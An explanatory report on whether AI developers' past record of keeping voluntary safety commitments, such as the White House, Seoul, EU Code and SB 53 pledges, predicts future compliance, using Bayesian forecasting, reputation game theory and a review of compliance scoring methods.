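# Whether an AI developer's record of keeping voluntary commitments predicts future compliance

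## What counts as keeping or breaking a voluntary commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that the party making it had no legal duty to make. Developers, meaning companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, have made many such promises since 2023. Most concern safety, such as promises to test a model before release, guard it against theft, or hold it back if it proves too dangerous. Courts enforce few of them, so governments drafting laws, firms buying models, and rivals deciding whether to slow down have to judge how far to rely on a new promise. The developer's earlier conduct is the obvious evidence. A record here means a list of a party's past commitments, including the ones it kept, and what it did about each.

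Compiling one takes judgement. People who agree on every fact about what a developer did can still disagree about whether it broke its word.

### The promises developers have made

The first large set came from Washington. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight:

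- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
- protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- publishing reports on what models can and cannot do
- research on risks to society
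- applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. For the July signatories, any commitment that mentions particular models covers only models more powerful than everything then on the market. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead set the threshold at the company's own best model to date. A September signatory could therefore have to publish a report on a model that a July signatory would not have had to report on.

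Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others had joined by February 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). According to the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each signatory promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

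A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Google has a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Some frameworks have contained a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready.

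Signing the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but the duties under the EU's AI Act that signatories can meet by following the Code are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026.

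California went further with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, but the developer decides the substance of each. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

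Developers largely choose what to promise in an SB 53 framework, but a promise is binding once made. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for the law and kept their older frameworks. Anyone compiling a record therefore has to note which document each promise appeared in.

### Ways a commitment can fail

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, divides failures into ignoring the rules, evading them and changing them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents this division with a case for each.

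Her example of ignoring a commitment is xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Evasion, or reinterpretation, is harder to identify. In February 2026 OpenAI rated a new model "High" for cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long stretches. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity, and no independent body exists to settle the dispute. The xAI case could equally count as evasion, because xAI also interpreted its limit as not covering coding models.

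A developer can also change a promise before it applies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Selective implementation is another kind of failure, in which a developer carries out some parts of a set of commitments and leaves others undone. The Midas Project alleges something like this about OpenAI's recent releases. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the complaint that OpenAI assessed the models under its older framework but published neither the risk tiers nor the loss-of-control assessment that its SB 53 framework describes. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. This is only a watchdog's allegation, but it matters for the definitions here because breaking this sort of promise would also violate SB 53.

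Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept some of its commitments, and red-teaming is the standard example. Companies say they do it, but outsiders do not know the results or even what the testers were looking for, as Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* complains. Vague wording makes checking harder. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria for the White House commitments because the text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. They also caution against treating a lack of disclosure as evidence of a breach. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their models, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving any public evidence. A compliance record should therefore have an "unknown" category that does not count as a breach.

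A commitment about models beyond the current frontier applies only if a company builds one, and a pledge to pause applies only if a model crosses the threshold without safeguards in place. Counting such promises as kept would credit a developer for situations it has not yet faced. Whether a commitment counts as broken can also depend on how recently the developer signed it. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* (2025) that it will not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken the Code if the signatory has not carried out every measure immediately after signing.

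### Whether rewriting a promise breaks it

Anthropic's decision revived an old argument over whether a developer breaks a commitment by amending it. One side holds that it does not if the developer reserved the right to amend. There is a good deal of support for this view in the documents. The Seoul signatories stated that their approaches "may evolve" and undertook to explain any changes publicly. SB 53 allows a developer to materially modify its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU Code requires developers to update their frameworks. Anyone relying on these promises had been told that the terms could change. There are also decent reasons to allow changes, since a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may measure the wrong thing three years later. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a related point about SB 53, that its lack of prescriptive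 standards is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, gives a less expected reason. Under the old version, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But if he is right that it existed, a rigid promise can bias the measurements that trigger it, and a developer might technically keep its promise by never finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

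The other side holds that a promise was never a constraint if the developer could withdraw it as soon as it became inconvenient. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's would be easy to discard at that point, because the investors and computing providers who fund large training runs will not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, later told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", which is close to what Hermle and Leicht had predicted. In July 2026 a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026),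 which reported the finding, adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

Whether a revised commitment counts as broken depends largely on why the developer revised it. The Seoul signatories tied their right to revise to "the evolving state of the science". A developer that raises a threshold because a better test has become available is using that clause as written, while one that drops a pledge to pause because its rivals will not pause has a weaker claim to it. But the clause covers everything in the text's numbered paragraphs, including the promise to hold back a dangerous model, so the wording alone does not settle whether the second developer has broken its commitment.

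This report counts conduct as a breach only if it contradicts a commitment as worded at the time. A developer can therefore avoid a breach by amending the commitment beforehand, but not by amending it afterwards. Suppose a developer makes ten promises, withdraws four before they fall due and keeps the other six. Counting only breaches would give it a perfect record despite the withdrawals. Counting every amendment as a breach would give it 60%, but a second developer that tightened four of its ten promises and kept all ten would get the same score. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an eleventh promise from the first developer needs to know both how many promises remained in force until they fell due (six of ten) and how many of those the developer kept (all six).

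For this reason, a record should log amendments separately from breaches, giving the date, the old and new wording, whether the change weakened or strengthened the promise, and the stated reason. The EU Code offers a workable model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A signatory that updates its framework attaches a dated, numbered changelog explaining how and why. In a separate assessment, it lists any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. SB 53 also treats the two differently. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a fine, while one that weakens it must only publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Until then, its website may show a version that is no longer in force, so whoever keeps the record should save dated copies.

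A list of breaches alone would also make developers that promise little look better than they should. Meta has not signed the Code, so it cannot breach it. A company that makes ten specific promises and breaks two may well be safer to deal with than one that promises little. If critics publish only the two breaches, the company's lawyers will advise it to make vaguer promises next time.

### How company pledges differ from treaties

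Treaties are the most familiar example of promises between parties with no ordinary court above them, and people often use them as a comparison when asking what counts as breaking a pledge. The comparison is useful, but treaties and voluntary commitments differ greatly in their terms for agreement, monitoring and exit.

| Instrument | Who agrees | Who monitors | How a party changes the terms or leaves |
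|---|---|---|---|
| Typical treaty | States, with one another | The other parties, sometimes with an inspectorate | Amendment by agreement; withdrawal usually by formal notice |
| White House commitments | Companies, with one government | No designated monitor | No exit procedure; meant to lapse once regulation arrives |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, in an announcement by the UK and South Korean governments | Mainly the companies, through public reporting | Approaches may evolve, with public reasons |
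| Safety framework | One company | The same company | A new version |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies, with the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | Withdrawal at any time; AI Act duties remain |
| SB 53 framework | One company, under state law | California's Attorney General, who can sue | A new version, with a justification within 30 days |

A developer can replace its own safety framework quickly and without anyone else's agreement, whereas a state that wants different treaty terms generally has to persuade the other parties. A state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. Signatories to the EU Code may leave at any time, but the European Commission says that providers outside the Code must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information.

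A party that can easily withdraw a promise seldom needs to break it. A low count of breaches among AI developers is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same count among states bound by a treaty that they can leave only slowly and publicly.

### Prediction and reputation

A developer's record predicts its conduct if developers that kept their earlier commitments are more likely to keep the next. Reputation is what governments, buyers and rivals believe about a developer because of its past conduct, and those beliefs can be much more favorable than the evidence supports, or less favorable. Gallagher describes Anthropic as the company with the strongest safety reputation, but the most important case in the same article is a pledge that Anthropic withdrew. Trust can also come before any record exists. The European Commission says that providers who adhere to the Code "benefit from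 increased trust" because they are open about their measures, but a company has no history under the Code on the day it signs.

If customers and officials punish a breach, a developer with a poor record may keep its next promise in order to repair its reputation. A forecaster who treated the record as a fixed measure of character would, in that case, wrongly predict another breach.

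## How a record of past conduct changes a forecast

One kept or broken promise should change a forecast more when reliable and unreliable parties would have behaved more differently in the same position. If nearly everyone would have kept the promise, keeping it reveals little. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. Except where a source is named, the numbers in these examples are invented to show the method.

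### Two types of company

A commitment is hard if keeping it when it falls due requires the company to give up something it wants, such as a launch date. Suppose every company is either reliable, and keeps a hard commitment with probability 0.9, or unreliable, and keeps one with probability 0.3. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a company thinks the two types are equally likely. Her probability that it will keep its next hard commitment is therefore the average of the two rates, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

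Then the company breaks one. A reliable company would have done this with probability 0.1 and an unreliable one with probability 0.7, so Bayes' rule gives

P(reliable | breach) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

Among 100 such companies, 50 of each type, five reliable ones and 35 unreliable ones break the promise. Five of the 40 that break it, or 12.5%, are therefore reliable. The probability that a company that broke the promise will keep its next costly commitment is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375.

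The forecaster can do the same calculation more quickly with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an act if the party is reliable divided by its probability if the party is not. For the breach, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. She multiplies her starting odds by this ratio, so even odds that the party is reliable become odds of one to seven. A ratio of 1 would not change her odds.

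| What the forecaster learns | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is reliable | Forecast for the next costly commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| It broke a costly commitment | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| It kept a costly commitment | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| It kept a cheap commitment | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.605 |
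| It broke a cheap commitment | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Nobody has reported a breach of a costly commitment, and outsiders discover half of all breaches | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Keeping an easy commitment barely changes the forecast, because an unreliable company would almost certainly have kept it too. A company would have to keep about 35 easy commitments to raise the forecast as much as keeping one demanding commitment would, and about 63 to offset breaking one. Keeping two demanding commitments would more than offset the same breach. A long list of easy commitments kept, or a compliance score based mostly on indicators that are easy to meet, is therefore weak evidence about whether a company will keep a demanding one.

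The last row covers commitments that outsiders cannot easily check, such as promises to red-team. Having no reported breaches is some evidence of reliability, but it raises the forecast by less than half as much as confirmation that the developer kept a promise that required a sacrifice. The likelihood ratio gets closer to 1 as breaches become harder for outsiders to discover.

A broken promise is weaker evidence that a company is unreliable if reliable companies would also have broken it under the same pressure. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) uses this idea in a theory of military alliances, in which a violation counts for less when many states are defaulting at once.

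The forecast also depends on the starting odds, which people often disagree about. An admirer who begins 90% sure that a company is reliable puts the chance of compliance at 0.84 before the breach and 0.64 after it. A critic who begins at 10% goes from 0.36 to 0.31. Both have reasoned correctly from the same breach, but their forecasts still differ widely. Further tests of promises that are hard to keep would bring the forecasts closer together, but AI developers have not been making promises for long, and few of the hard ones have come due.

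### Short records and the base rate

Since real companies do not divide into two types, a forecaster can treat each one as having a long-run rate of keeping promises, anywhere from 0 to 1. She can describe her beliefs about that rate with a Beta distribution, a family of curves that statisticians commonly use for this purpose. Beta(6,4) has an average of 0.60, which is the base rate, and carries as much weight as if she had already seen comparable companies keep six of ten comparable promises.

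Updating a Beta distribution takes only addition. If the company has since kept k of n promises, the new forecast is (6 + k) / (10 + n).

A company that has kept 2 of 5 commitments gets a forecast of 8/15, or 0.53, while one that has kept 20 of 50 gets 26/60, or 0.43. Both have a raw rate of 0.40, but five commitments are so few that a company with a decent long-run rate could easily have broken three of them by bad luck. The formula therefore gives the shorter record a weight of one third and the base rate two thirds, whereas the record of 50 commitments gets a weight of five sixths.

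The pull toward the average should be stronger when companies are much alike, because an odd record is then probably luck. With a Beta(60,40) prior, which has the same average of 0.6, a company that kept 2 of 5 promises gets a forecast of 0.59. If companies differ greatly, a few promises are enough to tell them apart. Under a Beta(0.6,0.4) prior, most companies keep nearly all their promises or almost none, and the same record gives 0.43.

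This also explains why one breach lowered the forecast so much in the two-type example. A single breach lowers the forecast from 0.60 to 0.375 in that example but only to 0.55 under Beta(6,4), because the two types, at 0.9 and 0.3, are much further apart than most companies are under Beta(6,4). A Beta prior with the same average and variance as the two types would also give exactly 0.375. So two people who disagree about how much one broken promise should matter may be disagreeing about how much developers differ.

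Choosing comparable cases is harder than the arithmetic. A promise to publish a report and a promise to halt a profitable product are both voluntary commitments, but a company could easily keep one and break the other. A forecaster who wants to predict whether a company will halt a product should use the base rate for promises of that kind. Few such cases exist, and including other kinds of promises makes the base rate less relevant.

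Withdrawn promises need a separate forecast. In the earlier example, a developer withdrew four of its ten promises and kept the rest. If the forecaster starts from Beta(6,4) both for leaving a promise in force and for keeping one that is in force, the chance that the developer leaves an eleventh promise in force is 12/20, or 0.60. The chance that it keeps that promise, if it leaves it in force, is 12/16, or 0.75. The chance of both is 0.45, whereas a forecast based only on breaches would be 0.75.

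### Many indicators from one company

The formula treats every promise as a separate trial. Scores for AI developers often consist of dozens of indicators, but many of these may depend on the same decision, so counting each as a separate observation could overstate the evidence. If a company decides not to publish a report on a new model, it may fail ten indicators that cover the report's contents.

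Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If any two of n indicators have a correlation of r, the average of all n is as precise as an average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 30 indicators and a correlation of 0.3 this comes to 30/9.7, or about 3. Adding more indicators of the same kind hardly helps. Three hundred of them would be worth 3.3, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/r, which is 3.33.

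Suppose a company passes 12 of 30 indicators, and a forecaster starts from Beta(6,4), which has a mean equal to the base rate of 0.60. If she counts the indicators as 30 trials, her forecast falls to 0.45. If she counts them as about three trials with the same pass rate, it falls to 0.55, only five percentage points below the base rate.

In the formula, r should be the correlation among indicators that remains after allowing for the company's lasting reliability. If a company passes thirty tests because it is reliable, their agreement reflects what the forecaster wants to detect. She needs to discount agreement that has a narrower cause, such as a single document, a single manager or a single grader's lenient reading. Nobody can separate the two precisely by observing one company once, so r is partly a guess. Even a rough guess is better than counting every indicator in full, which assumes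 that r is zero. A second round of scores a year later, about different models, would probably add more information than another thirty questions about the same release.

### Whether a breach changes the company

A company that has broken promises may break more for two reasons. It may have been unreliable all along, and the first breach only revealed this. Or the breach may have changed the company, perhaps because the staff who had insisted on the promise resigned.

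Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls lasting differences between individuals heterogeneity, and an effect of the event itself true state dependence. He studied the employment of married women. Those who had worked in the past were more likely to work later, and he wanted to know how much the experience of working had caused this.

He explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means that the event happens. If everyone draws from identical urns and puts the ball back, past draws predict nothing. If the urns have different mixtures that never change, a person's past draws help to estimate her mixture and so predict her later draws, although no draw affects another. If everyone starts with the same mixture but gets extra red balls after each red draw, then each red draw makes later ones more likely. If someone replaces part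 of each urn at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn, old draws are still informative, but less so as time passes.

The two types of company behave like urns with different, unchanging mixtures. Among companies that kept their first costly commitment, 75% keep the next. Among those that broke it, 37.5% do. A researcher who pooled all the companies might conclude that a breach makes the next one far more likely, yet in this example a breach changes nothing. Heckman sets out the error as a regression, which for promises would read

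kept(i, t) = φ(i) + δ × (number of commitments that company i kept before t) + noise.

Here φ(i) is the company's underlying tendency and δ is the effect of its earlier conduct. If the researcher gives every company the same φ, the estimate of δ includes the differences between companies and is too large. Heckman studied the same problem in women's employment. For women past their childbearing years, he found that earlier work affected later employment even after he allowed for differences between the women, but that methods that controlled poorly for those differences "dramatically overstate" the effect. For younger married women, the effect was weak.

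Separating the two explanations requires repeated observations of the same individuals. Heckman credits this point to a 1951 study of accident-prone people by Bates and Neyman. AI developers have each faced only a handful of burdensome commitments, far too few to separate the explanations, and even long histories would not always be enough. Suppose an urn starts with six red balls and four black, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. After two reds in five draws, the chance of red is 8/15. The Beta(6,4) calculation gives the same forecast after this and every other possible sequence of draws, even though it assumes that outcomes never change the company's long-run rate, while each draw changes the urn.

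A first breach may make later ones more likely, or it may merely reveal that the company is unreliable. The distinction may make no difference to someone who only wants a forecast, but it matters much more to a government deciding what to do. In the first case, preventing the breach has lasting benefits. In the second, preventing it hides the evidence and leaves the company as unreliable as before. A breach could also make later ones less likely, if the company sets out to repair its reputation.

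Gradual change fitted Heckman's data better than fixed differences between women. The unmeasured influences on a woman's choices became less correlated as the time between the choices grew. Companies probably change in a similar way as they acquire new executives, owners and investors. If a company had a 25% chance each year of changing so much that it became equally likely to be either type, the forecast that fell to 0.375 after a breach would rise to 0.53 after four years without new evidence. An old breach therefore deserves less weight than a recent one, and the same applies to kept promises.

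### Why extreme records tend to become less extreme

Companies with the best or worst records usually move closer to the average afterwards, even if none of them has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. An extreme record is generally due partly to luck, and there is no reason to expect the luck to continue.

Consider a hypothetical group of many companies whose long-run rates of keeping promises follow a Beta(6,4) distribution, and each of which has made five promises. Among companies that kept all five, the share of promises kept will fall from 100% to about 73% on their next promises, while among those that kept none it will rise from zero to 40%.

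Companies in the bottom group tend to improve even if nobody intervenes. A regulator that reprimands all of them may therefore conclude that reprimands work when it sees them go from keeping none of their promises to keeping 40%. To measure the effect, it should compare them with equally bad companies that it left alone. If the reprimanded companies went on to keep 60% of their promises and the others kept 40%, the reprimand would account for 20 points of the improvement. Stories of a company that reformed after a scandal need the same check, because people seldom start watching a company's promises closely until after an unusually bad year.

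### When conditions change

These calculations assume that the next promise will fall due under conditions much like those of the earlier ones. If the conditions differ, a longer record may not improve the forecast. Suppose a company has kept five costly commitments in a row. The two-type calculation gives a 99.6% probability that the company is reliable and a forecast of 0.90 for the next commitment. But if that commitment would cost ten times as much, and even reliable companies keep promises that expensive only half the time, the forecast should be about 0.50. The company is still very likely reliable, but the 0.90 forecast relies on a rate learned from cheaper promises.

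A developer's past record may be a poor guide to whether it will keep a pledge to pause, because such pledges become harder to honour as competitors catch up. An old record can also be a poor guide after a change of leadership, since the new leaders may have different goals.

Stronger enforcement would raise the forecast but make the record less informative. If a heavy fine led both types to keep a promise 95% of the time, the forecast would be 0.95 for any company, regardless of its record. Keeping the promise would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a spotless record under the fine would not help predict whether the company would keep an unenforced promise. Laws like SB 53 could have this effect on the parts of a safety framework they make binding.

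A reliable company may still be tempted to break its commitments. Pei, an economist at Northwestern University, models sellers who can all gain by betraying their buyers' trust, and even the seller with the lowest costs needs an incentive to behave well. Some incentives may come from inside the company. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) note that employees may feel aggrieved, and workplace morale may suffer, when an employer fails to honour its promises. A developer whose researchers would leave over a broken safety promise has a reason to keep its safety promises even if no customer would notice a breach, so a forecaster would want to know whether those researchers still work there.

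### Building trust in order to break it

The discussion so far has assumed that a company behaves the same whether or not anyone is keeping a record. But an unreliable company that knows others will judge it by its conduct has a reason to keep its promises for a while.

Game theorists used to have trouble explaining why an opportunist would behave well in a relationship with a known end. He has nothing to gain from good behaviour in the last round, so nobody trusts him in that round. Good behaviour in the round before therefore earns him nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) takes a game of this kind and adds a little uncertainty about what the players want. If the others think there is even a slight chance that a player is not an opportunist, an opportunist can gain by behaving well. With enough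 rounds left, he may do so until close to the end.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through an example with invented numbers. A board fills the same post five times in a row. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. A more capable candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board prefers and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance he shares its preference. If he doesn't, holding the post is worth 2 to him in each round, and following his own policy is worth another 1.

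For a single appointment, the board would choose the safe candidate, because one third is less than 0.5. For five rounds, Salonen and Wiberg find an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side could improve on by changing its own alone. The board appoints the abler man, and for the first three rounds he does what it wants, whatever his real preference. In the fourth round, if he is an opportunist, he is equally likely to do what the board wants or not. If he doesn't, the board appoints the safe candidate for the last round. If he does, the board is equally likely to reappoint him or choose the safe candidate. If reappointed, he follows his own policy.

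| Round | Board's belief that he shares its preference | Chance that he follows the board's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 5, after four good rounds | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The payoffs explain the coin toss in the fourth round, because they give the opportunist no reason to prefer either choice. If he follows his own policy then, he gets 3, followed by 1 in the last round when the board passes him over, for a total of 4. If he behaves, he gets 2, followed by an even chance of 3 or 1, for an average total of 4.

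Three rounds of perfect conduct leave the board's belief at one third, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved the same way, making the likelihood ratio exactly 1. Applying the Beta(6,4) formula to four good rounds would give a probability of 0.71 for a fifth, but the true probability is 0.5. The board still benefits, because concern for his reputation leads the candidate to follow the policy it wants for at least three rounds, even if he dislikes it.

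Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses the same problem more generally. One party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and only actions can show whether the other is reliable. Someone who keeps supplying accurate information or useful services becomes credible, and this credibility can sustain a long arrangement without a binding contract. Sobel also describes when it is advantageous to "cash in" on the reputation. As Salonen and Wiberg put it, an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to get more opportunities later.

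A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows when an opportunist would break a promise. Suppose that other people's trust is worth 2 a year to a company, that a breach would destroy it from next year onwards, and that the company values each year at 90% of the year before. The lost trust would be worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, so the company will keep any promise that costs less than 18 and break any that costs more. It might keep a hundred promises that cost 1 each and then break the first that costs 25. Until that breach, its record would look the same as that of a company that meant to keep every promise.

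The threshold falls if the company doubts it will survive long enough to benefit from the trust. If that doubt leads it to value each year at only half of the year before, the trust is worth 2 instead of 18. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal model, where fear of exit can remove the usual incentive to build a reputation even for a very patient player. A developer that thinks it is about to lose a decisive race may reason the same way.

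One defence is to raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who passes information to a decision-maker whose aims may secretly differ from his. She can hide her bias for a time to keep receiving honest advice. If the possible conflict is large, the best equilibrium for both starts with unimportant decisions and moves to more important ones. The stakes grow at a rate that leaves a biased decision-maker indifferent between waiting and acting on her bias, so there is some chance in every round that she reveals it. Each round of good conduct is therefore evidence about her aims, unlike the first three rounds in Salonen and Wiberg's example. The larger the possible conflict, the less important the first decisions should be and the faster the stakes should grow.

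Some experimental evidence supports starting small. Atakan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Andreoni and Samuelson in which subjects twice played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The results supported the prediction that subjects would earn most if the stakes were small the first time. In a later experiment, players who could set the stakes themselves chose to start small.

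A government could apply this idea by asking a developer for promises that are slightly harder to keep each time, such as a week's delay and then a month's, before relying on the developer for anything larger. But in Atakan and colleagues' model, one of the two parties always controls the stakes. Nobody controls the stakes of a pause pledge that way, because the pledge takes effect when a model crosses a threshold. When the pledge is first tested, it could be harder to keep than any of the developer's earlier promises.

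## How researchers score compliance

The most detailed count of AI developers' kept commitments comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Other researchers have scored the text of safety frameworks, graded developers on their general safety practices, or kept a running log of violations. Some of these methods measure what a company has promised, others measure what it has published, and very few measure what it did.

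### Thirty questions about eight commitments

Wang and colleagues split each of the eight commitments into smaller questions, called indicators, based on the commitment's own wording. In one sentence of the seventh, for example, companies agree to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and that sentence became four indicators. The red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the risks the commitment lists. The public reporting commitment became seven. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit.

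The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in all. They used only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and usage policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because a company could then control its own score by deciding what to publish. They collected the main documents by hand, then ran a scripted search through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read everything it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

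Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous because two people awarding points at random, each at the final rate of 53%, would agree about half the time. The scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. All four researchers then discussed the other 117 judgements until they settled on a score for each. Many disputes arose because the commitments were vague or it was unclear how they applied to a given company.

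The average score was 53.3%, based on the score sheet's total of 256 points out of 480. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple scored lowest with 4 points (13.3%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The abstract gives the average as 53% in the preprint, 54% in the conference proceedings and 52% on the publisher's website.

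Only one point separates each of the top four companies from the next, and the scorers initially disagreed on about seven points per company. The order also depends on the weighting. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has two. Weighting each commitment equally instead lowers the average score to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. The seven reporting points may also depend on one or two documents, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent observations would.

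A much larger gap separates members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, from the other companies. Its six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Part of this gap comes from two indicators on sharing information with other companies, which all six members passed largely because they belonged to the Forum. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

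The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September ones, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. This is nearly the same finding as the one about the Forum's members, who are six of the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company would have done anyway.

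### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence for that indicator. It doesn't by itself show that the company broke a promise, because the company may have done the work without publishing enough about it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming, because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe tests its Firefly image generator internally and got a zero for much the same reason.

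The result is therefore a disclosure score, which measures compliance using only what a company has published about itself. If the company's statements are true and the criteria are strict enough, the score sets a lower limit on compliance, but actual compliance could be far higher. Eleven of the 16 companies got no credit for any security measure protecting their model weights. Some may guard the weights well and say little about it, since describing the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators. The others could probably say more without putting their models at risk.

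Companies can be lenient when researchers ask them directly about their own compliance. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories a year after the first commitments, and six replied. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that material towards public reporting but not information sharing, because they required a company to share something it had not already made public.

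Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the paper notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

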